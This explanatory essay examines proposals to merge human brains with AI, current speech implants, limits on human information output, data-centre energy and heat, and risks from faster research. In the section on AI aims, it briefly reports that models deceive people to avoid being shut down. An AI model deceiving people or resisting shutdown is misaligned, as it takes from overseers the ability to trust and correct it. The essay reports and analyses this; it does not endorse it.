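Kurzweil wants to merge humans with machines mostly because the brain is limited. It has room for about a hundred trillion connections, and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light. Machines can also copy skills to each other, while each person has to learn a skill such as French from the beginning. Kurzweil wants to combine these strengths with the human talent for recognizing patterns. He expects billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's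 capillaries, to communicate directly with neurons. Once machine intelligence is inside the brain, he expects its power to at least double every year while biological intelligence stays about the same, so the machine part "will ultimately predominate".

The merger is also Kurzweil's answer to people who say that technological change can't keep accelerating because humans couldn't follow it. He agrees that unenhanced humans couldn't, but thinks merged ones could.

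Kurzweil has made dated forecasts for several stages. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a machine would be indistinguishable from a person. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he wrote that implants would improve people's memory and thinking in the 2020s. According to *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024), his 2024 book keeps to his original timetable, with AI at human level by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

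Accounts of the 2024 book differ on when brains will connect to the cloud. Smith, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives the 2030s, while Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes a passage that puts interfaces with "layers of virtual neurons" at around 2045. The two dates are compatible if the first connections come in the 2030s and the large gains later. According to the book's website, The Singularity Is Nearer, intelligence will increase a millionfold by 2045. That takes 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, a machine part that starts out equal to the brain would have had to start in 2025, and one first connected in 2035 would need to be about a thousand times as powerful as the brain from the first day.

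Kurzweil also gives merger as a reason not to fear AI. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as saying that "the AIs will become part of us", so people will be the ones doing whatever the AIs do.

Estep is more worried and recommends merging as a precaution. Estep argues that if current trends continue, AI will almost certainly become better than people at virtually everything that gives them fulfilment. People who remain separate would then risk becoming irrelevant even if the machines left them alone, and might risk extinction if the machines did interfere with them. Estep thinks merging would protect people to some degree against both, and wants at least as much investment in it as in conventional AI safety research. Estep also suggests having AI systems design the merger technology.

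### What implants can do now

The best current interfaces help people who are paralysed. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns them into the most likely words.

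Over 19 months, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. With his earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and expert interpreters, he had managed 6 or 7 words a minute.

In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99 percent of words right. Results were worse in everyday use, where he rated 53 percent of his sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13 percent, and marked 26 percent as mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were spread evenly, 99 percent word accuracy would have made about 90 percent of them perfect. The 53 percent figure suggests word accuracy of roughly 94 percent. He also rated strictly and often ran several sentences together, which lowered the score.

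The table compares this with other results. In *attempted* speech, the person tries to move their mouth, with or without making a sound, and in *imagined* speech they only think the words.

| Method | People | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech with sound, copying (2026) | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Attempted silent speech, copying (2026) | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
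| Attempted finger movements on a keyboard (2026) | 2 | Open | Up to 22 | 1.6% |
| Imagined speech (2025) | 3 | 50 | Not given | 14–33% |
| Imagined speech (2025) | 2 | 125,000 | Not given | 26–54% |
| Attempted speech, earlier system | 1 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Attempted speech, earlier system | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, covers the two earlier systems, which were faster than the newer ones but got about one word in four wrong. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts ordinary conversation at 160 words a minute and typing on a phone at 36.

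The figures for imagined speech, from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, are much worse than those for attempted speech, so the most accurate implants still depend on people trying to move their bodies. The keyboard system also relies on attempted movement, with each letter corresponding to a finger and a direction, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis*. The faster of its two users, who had a spinal cord injury, started at 30 to 40 characters a minute, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. He reached 110 with practice, although the decoding software's design never changed and its accuracy stayed about the same. Much of the improvement evidently came from his brain learning a new skill.

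Implants can also move a cursor. Card and colleagues measured 2.9 bits per second when their patient chose among 196 small squares on a screen, or about one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. A camera that tracked his eyes reached only 0.8 bits per second on the same task. With larger squares, however, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second against the implant's 1.7, so a healthy person would be unlikely to accept brain surgery just to move a cursor.

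Few people have used implanted brain–computer interfaces to communicate. A 2025 review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, found 29 patient cases in 15 studies of electrodes that penetrate the brain's surface. Most systems need a cable through the skin, and one man with ALS depends on trained carers for about 20 minutes of setup a day. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had spoken with her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words.

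Speech implants also read signals from the brain but send nothing back to it, so the user reads the words on a screen or hears them like everyone else. Implants restore abilities lost to illness or injury, but none of these systems makes a healthy person think faster or remember more, which Kurzweil expected implants to do in the 2020s.

### Ten bits per second

Adding electrodes to a brain-computer interface may not help much, because people may not have much more information to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character adds only about one bit because English is so predictable.

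By the same conversion, the man with ALS communicates at up to 4.7 bits per second, the faster keyboard user at 1.8, and two people in ordinary conversation at about 13. Current speech implants are therefore within a factor of three of natural speech. At 10 bits per second, a record of everything a person deliberately does in a 16-hour day would take up about 72 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph.

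Even exceptional performers stay near this rate. The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* describes Tommy Cherry, a teenager who solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including the time he spent studying it. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, and identifying one of them takes 65 bits, so the whole performance averages about 5 bits per second. The rate during the study phase must have been higher, because that phase took only part of the time.

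The senses take in about 100 million times as much information as people act on, a ratio Zheng and Meister call largely unexplained. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they also joke that typing through an implant with an enormous number of electrodes might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". This is a good objection if the question is how much information the nervous system processes, but it matters less for merging minds, because Sauerbrei also found the argument about conscious tasks convincing.

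Matt Angle of Paradromics, which markets its implants on their high data rates, gives a higher limit. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he puts the bottleneck at less than 50 bits per second, which is up to five times as high but still tiny compared with what a computer can receive.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies on a fixed task, so nobody has measured what a brain could do with an output the human body doesn't have. Someone who could control ten robot arms might learn to act faster than 10 bits per second, although typists already use ten fingers without exceeding that limit. More electrodes would still make interfaces more reliable and less tiring, even if they didn't make anyone think faster.

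### A proposal to connect brains to the cloud

Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, propose connecting the brain directly to a supercomputer using three kinds of nanorobots, which would travel through the bloodstream and cross into the brain. One kind would sit inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and another beside each of its roughly 200 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons communicate. The third would enter the glial cells, which surround and support neurons. Together they would transmit up to 6 × 10^16 bits per second to the supercomputer through optical fibres.

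The data from a single person would slightly exceed IDC's estimate of what the whole world created or copied each second in 2025. Under the proposal, people would have instant access to nearly all human knowledge and could experience parts of another person's life through that person's senses.

Martins and colleagues think such an interface is conceivable within 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049. None of the three kinds of nanorobot exists, and neither does the factory that would make them. Going from 256 electrodes to one sensor per neuron would take 28 doublings. To finish by 2049, engineers would have to double the number of sensors about every ten months. The proposal is better read as a description of what a complete interface would require than as a plan for building one.

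Reading every synapse would give a computer a detailed record of brain activity, but it wouldn't remove the limit on decisions. The person might still make only 10 bits' worth of choices each second. Software could perhaps predict those choices before the person made them, but this would save time only because the computer would be choosing instead of the person.

### A shrinking human share

Suppose someone builds a fast, safe, two-way interface. If the human and machine parts start with equal processing power, and the machine part doubles every year as Kurzweil expects, the brain's share of the processing after t years is 1/(1 + 2^t).

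| Years after merging | Human share of processing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

The human share would fall to 0.1 percent even without hyperexponential growth. With a constant doubling time of two years, this would take 20 years instead of ten.

Nobody can say exactly when the two parts would be equal, because the estimates of the brain's raw computing power that Martins and colleagues cite run from 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second. This thousandfold range is about ten doublings, so it shifts the whole table by up to ten years.

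The human part of a merged system can steer it even while doing only a small share of the processing. The head of a company with 100,000 employees does perhaps a thousandth of a percent of its thinking, but still decides which factories to close. Ten bits per second is enough to pick one of a thousand options every second, provided the machine part prepares good options. People already act on only a tiny fraction of what their senses take in, and they usually still feel in control.

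But managers keep control only if they understand what their staff tell them, recognize bad work, and can replace people who ignore instructions, and only if the company waits for their decisions. None of these conditions might hold for a person attached to a machine a thousand times as powerful. Competition would most directly weaken the last one, because waiting for the person slows the machine down.

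Suppose a machine takes an hour to do a task and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Skipping the check would cut the total from 70 minutes to 60, which many people would think too small a gain to justify the risk. After ten doublings in speed, the machine takes 3.5 seconds, but the person still takes ten minutes. The check now takes more than 99 percent of the total time, and a rival who skips it works about 170 times as fast. If the extra power is used to do more tasks at once instead, the person has the same 3.5 seconds to check each one to keep up.

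People could respond by making fewer and larger decisions. Someone who spent ten minutes each morning setting the machine's goals would slow it down by less than 1 percent. But after ten doublings, each day's goals would have to cover as much work as the machine did in nearly three years at the start. The person could still choose a direction but would understand less and less of what followed from it. Estep describes the same shift from doing work to supervising it inside AI companies, and connecting the supervisor's brain to the machine doesn't prevent it.

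Legal speed limits, like the approval rules for new drugs, could take away the advantage of skipping human checks, but people could have that protection without implants.

The shrinking share also weakens the argument that merging prevents irrelevance. An employer would want a merged worker only if the combination did better than the machine alone, and a person who mainly adds delay makes it do worse. Merged people could still prosper if they owned their machine parts and kept what those parts earned, but they could get the same benefit without surgery by owning shares in an AI company.

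Kurzweil would probably reject the comparison, since in his view the machine part belongs to the person as much as the neurons do. On this view, when the machine part makes a decision, the person has made it. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a person.

### Whether the person survives

Kurzweil himself raised the difficulty in Scientific American by imagining that he walked into a scanner and a copy of his mind woke up in a computer. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and is delighted that the technology works. "But wait, is this really me?" he asked, since the old Ray still exists in his biological brain. The copy's memories and confidence can't settle the question, because it would say the same things whether or not it was really him.

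Replacing the brain gradually seems safer. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of a person's neurons every month with electronic parts that behave identically. The person talks normally and never notices a change. If replacing 1 percent doesn't end a life, the argument goes, then neither does replacing the next 1 percent, and after 100 months the same person has an electronic brain. People already survive the replacement of much of their bodies' material over the years.

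One weakness is that many harmless steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. Another is that the surgeons could keep the old neurons and reassemble them. There would then be two candidates for the original person, one with the old brain and one with the unbroken history, and it isn't obvious which has the better claim.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who hope to merge with AI usually assume that a person is a pattern of information. But it is hard to see how one person could exist in two places at once, as a pattern can. If the assumption is wrong, someone who replaces their brain may die and leave behind a machine that believes it survived. Derek Parfit had already given a possible reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that strict identity isn't what matters, and that the existence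 of a future being with one's memories and character may be about as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit's reply comforts only people who can accept it, and no experiment could show whether the rest are right to worry. Kurzweil also concedes that no objective test can determine whether a machine is conscious. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to replace a healthy brain, but a much weaker objection to an implant that leaves the brain intact, since the original person is still there and could in principle disconnect.

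Kurzweil also asks what difference would remain between a brain enhanced a millionfold by implants and a copied brain enhanced just as much. Only the first includes a living brain, which does about a millionth of the processing. If that living part no longer controls anything, the two may behave very similarly, though they would still differ in whether anyone had died.

### The living body

Some philosophers think a mind can't be separated from its body. *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* (Svensson, 2021) draws on the fifteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Cusa, who divided intelligence into calculation and the ability to reflect on whether the categories used in a calculation fit the situation. Svensson argues that this reflective ability depends on having an organic body that acts in the present, and that a computer can only apply fixed categories taken from the past.

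Svensson's argument has aged badly as a claim about what AI can do. Its examples are rigid systems that fail outside narrow tasks, while current models work on loosely described problems and find their own methods. The argument is stronger against uploading. A copied brain without a body would lose hunger, tiredness, hormones and the feedback from moving around, and nobody knows how much of a person's character depends on these. Kurzweil accepts that machine minds will need bodies, and expects these to be virtual or engineered. He also acknowledges that a body with different needs might produce different emotions. If so, even a perfect copy could soon become someone else.

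Implants avoid most of this problem because the user keeps a living body. The results in the table give the argument some support, since software reads attempted movements far better than imagined words. But that may only be because the surgeons put the electrodes in areas that control movement.

### Power over the user

An implant that can read a person's words also lets other people collect them. The man with ALS could switch on a privacy mode that stopped all recording, but otherwise the system saved his data to train its software. Reading someone's private thoughts is much harder, and for now an implant can't do it without the user's cooperation. The software in the imagined-speech study trained on up to an hour of prompted inner speech from each volunteer, along with earlier recordings of attempted speech, and still got at least 14 percent of words wrong with a vocabulary of only 50.

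The speech decoder can also produce sentences the user didn't intend, because it uses language models to choose the most plausible sentence. It once produced "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", which the man marked as incorrect but a listener might have believed. He could check the screen and fix mistakes, but a company or an attacker who altered the language model could shift a user's wording in ways that are harder to notice.

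The danger would be much greater if the interface could also write to the brain, as a real merger requires. Martins and colleagues mention manipulating information in the brain as one use of their nanorobots, and Kurzweil wrote in 2008 that nanobots would be able to reprogram neural connections. Whoever controlled such a device could change what its user wanted, and the user might mistake the interference for an ordinary change of mind. Encryption and an off switch would help, but someone who relied on a machine for 99.9 percent of their thinking would find it very hard to switch it off.

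Users also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Second Sight, an American maker of retinal implants for blind people, ran short of money in 2020, leaving hundreds of users with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair. Losing support for an implant that handles part of one's memory or judgement would be much worse. Estep notes that a few powerful people and companies are already setting the terms of the merger, often without much deliberation.

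Access would probably be unequal as well, at least at first, and falling computing prices, the usual reply to this concern, might not undo the effects. If the price halved every year, an interface that cost $1 million would cost about $1,000 ten years later. By then, the first users could have used their advantage to gain property and political power that don't get cheaper. Cheap interfaces would also put pressure on people who don't want one. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes an imaginary conversation in which a woman named Molly worries about this pressure and about ending up as a pet. A machine from 2048 assures her that it reveres its biological heritage. Kurzweil adds that keeping people biological would use only a tiny part of the solar system's matter and energy. That means machines would have enough resources to keep people, but it doesn't give them a reason to, and Molly points out that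 humans have looked after the rain forest badly.

### Whether a connection gives AI good aims

Connecting a human brain to an AI lets them exchange information but doesn't by itself change what either is trying to achieve, just as two companies can link their computers and remain rivals. A connection therefore wouldn't by itself remove an AI's reasons to harm us, which is how merging is supposed to protect people from extinction. If an AI had harmful aims, an interface would give it access to a human brain as well as to the internet.

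If the AI already had good aims, however, people would be fairly safe from it without merging. Merging helps prevent extinction mainly in the cases in between, where an AI takes its aims from the person it is connected to. Current models fit this description if, as Estep argues, they simply adopt their users' goals. Estep sees the remaining problem as choosing which of the human values in their training to keep.

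That is a reasonable account of how the models usually behave, but it makes the users the source of the danger. Some people want to do harm, and a merger would make them more capable too. Kurzweil admits that the Singularity will make people more able to act on their destructive inclinations. Estep also acknowledges reports that models deceive people, often to avoid being shut down, and says they do so because they imitate human examples. A machine that resists shutdown because it is imitating people would be just as hard to shut down as one with a goal of its own.

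Estep's suggestion that AI systems should design the merger technology has a related problem. Before the merger that is meant to make those systems trustworthy, people would already have to trust them to design a device with access to the brain.

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that people will start connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, with the largest gains around 2045. Martins and colleagues' interface would arrive between 2039 and 2049. Even if everything works, people would live for years, and perhaps for two decades, alongside machines at least as capable as themselves before merging with them, and would need some other way to stay safe.

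## Risks to the planet

People who merge with machines would still need a habitable planet, and rapid growth in information processing could damage it in two ways. Data centres use electricity, water and metals, and they give off heat. Faster research could also produce dangerous technologies before anyone has a defence against them. The environmental damage is easier to measure and has been fairly small so far. A dangerous technology could do far more harm, but nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

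### Electricity, emissions, water and materials

The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50 percent. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*, so data centres accounted for 1.7 percent of the total and about a twelfth of the year's growth.

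The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity. This forecast has barely changed since April 2025, when The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gave the agency's figure as 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan uses. Investment has boomed since then, but shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely. After 2030, the IEA thinks demand could exceed its forecast.

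The energy an AI system needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and a thousandfold increase cancels three years of tenfold gains.

Data centres also have large local effects that the global share does not show. The IEA estimates that they will account for almost half the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, and more than half in Japan. Worldwide, air conditioning and other cooling add more to demand than data centres do. They account for over 40 percent of the growth in energy demand to 2035 in all three scenarios of the IEA's latest outlook, according to the Chinese financial news site Jinrongjie (金融界, 2026).

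Emissions from data centres should roughly double to 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. That would be about 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation, or around 1 percent of today's global carbon dioxide emissions from energy use.

Figures for water and materials are rougher. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, and projected that this would rise to about 1,200 billion by 2030. Even the higher figure is well under 0.1% of the fresh water that people withdraw, but a large data centre can still strain local supplies in a dry area. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste over the decade to 2030. By comparison, people threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone.

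Data centres may also warm their surroundings, but it is unclear by how much. One paper found land surfaces up to 9°C hotter around some data centres. The blogger Masley disputes this and thinks the study measured the hot surfaces that any large building has, not heat from the computers.

### The 6.5-year countdown

In April 2026, William Zhu and Lei Zhu forecast that heat building up on Earth would breach a critical limit in less than 6.5 years. Their calculation, in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, needs only three numbers:

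- The Earth can warm by another 0.3°C before it is 1.5°C hotter than in pre-industrial times.
- Each degree of warming takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, most of which goes into the ocean, so 0.3°C takes about 1.42 × 10^23 joules.
- The Earth gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year, because it absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it sends back into space.

Dividing 1.42 × 10^23 by 2.19 × 10^22 does give 6.5 years, but the calculation includes no growth in AI. Zhu and Zhu use it for a scenario in which the energy imbalance stays at its present level. They include AI's heat only in a separate scenario, where it shortens the countdown to four or five years.

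The Earth's energy imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, which trap heat that arrived as sunlight. Zhu and Zhu accept that carbon emissions are the main cause, yet they call the imbalance "waste heat" and give an equation in which it equals the heat from human activity, plus AI's heat, minus whatever AI saves. Human activity produces far too little heat for this equation to be right. The imbalance is about 690 terawatts over the whole Earth. The world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, or about 20 terawatts (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*). Even if all of that energy ends up as heat, it supplies about 3 percent of the imbalance.

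The world may well pass 1.5°C of warming within 6.5 years, but heat from computers will have contributed almost nothing to it. Zhu and Zhu's numbers imply warming of 0.46°C a decade, faster than the recent rate of about 0.27°C estimated by the climate scientist Piers Forster and colleagues. But Forster's team also put human-caused warming at 1.36°C in 2024, which left only 0.14°C, less than half of the 0.3°C. At 0.27°C a decade, that takes about five years.

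Zhu and Zhu then make a much bigger claim, predicting an "irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem" at 1.5°C. Nothing in the calculation implies a sudden collapse at that temperature, which governments adopted in 2015 as a target for limiting damage. The damage gets worse with each further fraction of a degree, and some changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, may become impossible to stop. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

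### How far computing is from heating the Earth

The Earth's surface covers 510 trillion square metres, so 20 terawatts of human energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its 2021 assessment, put the extra heating from greenhouse gases since 1750 at about 3.3 watts per square metre, more than 80 times as much. (The present imbalance is smaller than 3.3 because a warmer Earth radiates more heat and because air pollution reflects some sunlight.)

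Data centres draw an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The table shows how much they would have to grow to match some larger sources of heat. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 14 percent a year, which means doubling about every five years.

| Heat to match | Watts per square metre | Doublings needed | Years at 14% a year | Annual growth needed to get there in 6.5 years |
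|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use today | 0.04 | 8.5 | 44 | 2.5-fold |
| The Earth's energy imbalance | 1.36 | 13.6 | 70 | 4.3-fold |
| Heating from greenhouse gases | 3.3 | 14.9 | 77 | 4.9-fold |

Including the heat that power stations lose when they generate the electricity could triple the starting figure, but this would reduce the number of doublings needed by only about one and a half. To match the heating from greenhouse gases, data centres would have to use about 1,700 terawatts, more than 80 times humanity's current energy use.

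The scenario in which AI shortens the countdown is even less realistic. To shorten it from 6.5 years to five, data centres' power use would have to grow about eightfold every year, and to shorten it to four, it would have to grow 17-fold every year. In 2025 it grew by 17 percent. At the IEA's projected pace, the heat from all the world's data centres would shorten the countdown by about seven hours.

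How much computing heats the planet also depends on the source of its electricity. Zhu and Zhu (*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, part 1, 2026) point out that solar and wind power only redirect energy that the Earth already receives. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) dismisses carbon-free energy as a temporary palliative, on the grounds that more computing will still heat the atmosphere. This is true of nuclear power, including fusion, but wrong for wind and mostly wrong for solar. Solar power can add some heat because dark panels can absorb more sunlight than the ground beneath them would.

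Waste heat would eventually become a serious limit if energy use never stopped growing. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15 percent a year would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years. But 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centres, and they apply it to the whole world's energy use. Starting from the energy use of data centres alone adds about 40 years. At 2.1 percent, the average growth rate of world energy use since 1964, the oceans would take over 450 years to boil.

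The blogger dshr (2026) notes in *The Kelvin Limit* that people would be in trouble much sooner. If energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year, the heat released by human activity would match today's greenhouse heating in about 200 years. This is a good reason to doubt that energy use can grow exponentially for centuries, but for the next few decades the carbon emissions from a data centre's power supply matter far more than the heat from its chips.

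### Inventions that arrive before their defences

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe another way acceleration could end in catastrophe, in which AI advances sciences such as biology faster than people can understand or govern the results. Faster research would also help defenders, so it isn't obvious that the danger would grow. People who expect it to grow usually argue that defences need more than research.

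A weapon can do harm as soon as one group has it, whereas a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and delivered to most of the people at risk. Suppose a new threat takes 24 months of research, while its defence takes 12 months of research followed by 12 months of testing, manufacture and delivery. If work on both starts together, they are ready at the same time. If AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the threat is ready after 2.4 months and the defence after 13.2, which leaves people exposed for almost 11 months. The real gap could be longer, because defenders often start work only once they know about the threat.

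Better tools also let more people do dangerous work. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s. Few groups want a global catastrophe, but as the necessary skill and equipment become easier to obtain, even a few may be enough to cause one.

Acceleration would leave less time to learn from survivable accidents. A technology might go through a stage when serious but survivable accidents happen at random, once every two years on average. If the stage lasts ten years, people can expect five such warnings, and the chance of getting none is less than 1 percent. If it lasts one year, the chance of getting none is about 61 percent. If people did ten times as much with the technology in that year, accidents might also happen ten times as often. People could then still expect five warnings, but they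 would come about ten weeks apart on average, and few accident investigations finish that quickly.

People sometimes see a danger before it causes an accident. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Stopping this early is the best kind of protection, but it relies on someone spotting the problem in time and on every laboratory holding back, both of which get harder as discoveries come faster.

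Expert estimates of these dangers vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one study's estimate that the chance of extinction from an engineered disease is "extremely low", while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. These estimates are opinions, because there is no record of past cases to calculate from. For natural hazards, the long survival of humans and their ancestors provides such a record, and it suggests an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 8,000 per century. If Ord is even roughly right, the dangers people create are much greater than the natural ones.

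Defenders also have some advantages. They usually have more money and computing power than attackers, and some protections work against many threats. Cleaner indoor air, for example, slows the spread of almost any airborne disease, including ones nobody has designed yet.

### Software flaws in 2026

Software should favour defenders more than most fields do, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours. It is also the field where AI has sped up attackers and defenders the most. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

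More recorded software flaws can be good news, since the flaws already existed and someone has now found them. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. The company credits language models for the volume.

Most software has fewer people maintaining it than Microsoft's does. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. According to a November article in Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws on the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total had a fix. Some of the reports must have been recent, so the share will probably rise, but for now AI finds these flaws much faster than people repair them.

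Attackers have exploited about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. Because the total has doubled, the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 this year.

Most of the delay in fixing a software flaw comes after its discovery. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm the flaw and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and then users have to install it. AI can help with much of this, so the backlog could shrink, at least for software that someone still maintains. A new disease would be harder to deal with, because human immune systems can't be updated automatically the way software can.

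### Extinction or merger

In *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, Buttazzo (2023) thinks the acceleration of AI leads to one of two extremes, which he calls self-destruction and immortality. His argument for self-destruction is that living things coexist peacefully only while there is enough for everyone, and humanity's energy use has grown exponentially along with its technology. Superintelligent machines would also need ever more energy and would come into conflict with people over it. By then people would depend on machines for almost everything, and they would lose the conflict.

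Buttazzo proposes that humans avoid these risks by merging with machines. The merger would end with people uploading their minds, which he equates with immortality because they could restore their minds from backups. He rejects halting AI research because he expects a ban to drive the work underground, where it would be less predictable and more dangerous.

Energy scarcity doesn't make conflict between people and machines inevitable. The Earth receives solar energy more than 8,000 times as fast as people use energy, and far more is available in space. Machines might still fight people over land or power stations. Even if scarcity did make conflict inevitable, merging with machines wouldn't remove it, because Buttazzo's immortal digital minds would also run on electricity, and he expects them to spread through the solar system. A less serious problem is that he gives the world's energy consumption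 in 2021 as 175 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a thousand times too low and only about a third of what data centres alone used in 2025. This is probably a unit error, and the exponential trend doesn't depend on it.

His objection to a ban has some force, although secrecy would be harder than he suggests. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite, so a large one is difficult to hide. It is harder to find out what its chips are computing than to detect the building.

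There are more than two possibilities. Progress could slow down before machines become superintelligent. People could keep control of capable machines without merging with them, or gradually lose influence to machines that never harm them. A catastrophe could kill billions and leave survivors who never rebuild. Researchers count this as an existential risk even though it falls short of extinction. People might also merge with machines and later go extinct.

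Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a more general reason to doubt that merger and extinction are the only possible futures. He distinguishes risk, where one can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where one can't list the outcomes. Future inventions are mostly uncertain in this sense, because anyone who knew enough to predict one could probably start making it today. Buttazzo says that the century will be full of surprises, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it can end in only two ways. Treating merger as the only alternative to extinction would also make almost any risk in pursuing it seem worth taking, including the risks of handing part of one's brain to a machine.

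### What faster research could repair

Accelerating research could also help the planet. In *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, Turner (2025) notes that machine learning already helps grid operators balance supply and demand as wind and sunshine vary, detects deforestation in satellite images, and improves warnings of floods, droughts and fires. These systems need a steady supply of measurements, so Turner considers it a mistake for the United States to shrink the agencies that collect them. He also worries that AI will speed up the use of natural resources, and thinks people's unwillingness to change is a bigger obstacle than a lack of analysis.

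Buttazzo lists neural networks that have outperformed doctors at detecting skin cancer, lung cancer and several other diseases. Finding new treatments would matter more, though patients would still have to wait for clinical trials.

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's final consumption. That is nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030. The saving depends on companies overcoming several barriers, above all a lack of digital skills. The IEA also expects economic growth from AI to raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, which could cancel out even the full saving.

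Zhu and Zhu hope that each joule used for computing could save ten joules elsewhere. Their example is planning better routes for the world's 40,000 or so large cargo ships. By their account, the calculation would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. That fuel would hold far more energy than the calculation used, but the example does little to justify data centres that use 485 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

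AI's benefits to the climate don't have to be large to outweigh its harm. If data centres cause about 1 percent of energy emissions in 2035, AI only has to cut the other 99 percent by about a hundredth to offset them. Cheaper batteries or better solar cells could easily do that, provided someone builds them and connects them to the grid, and people don't spend the savings on more energy. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will, so governments could determine whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

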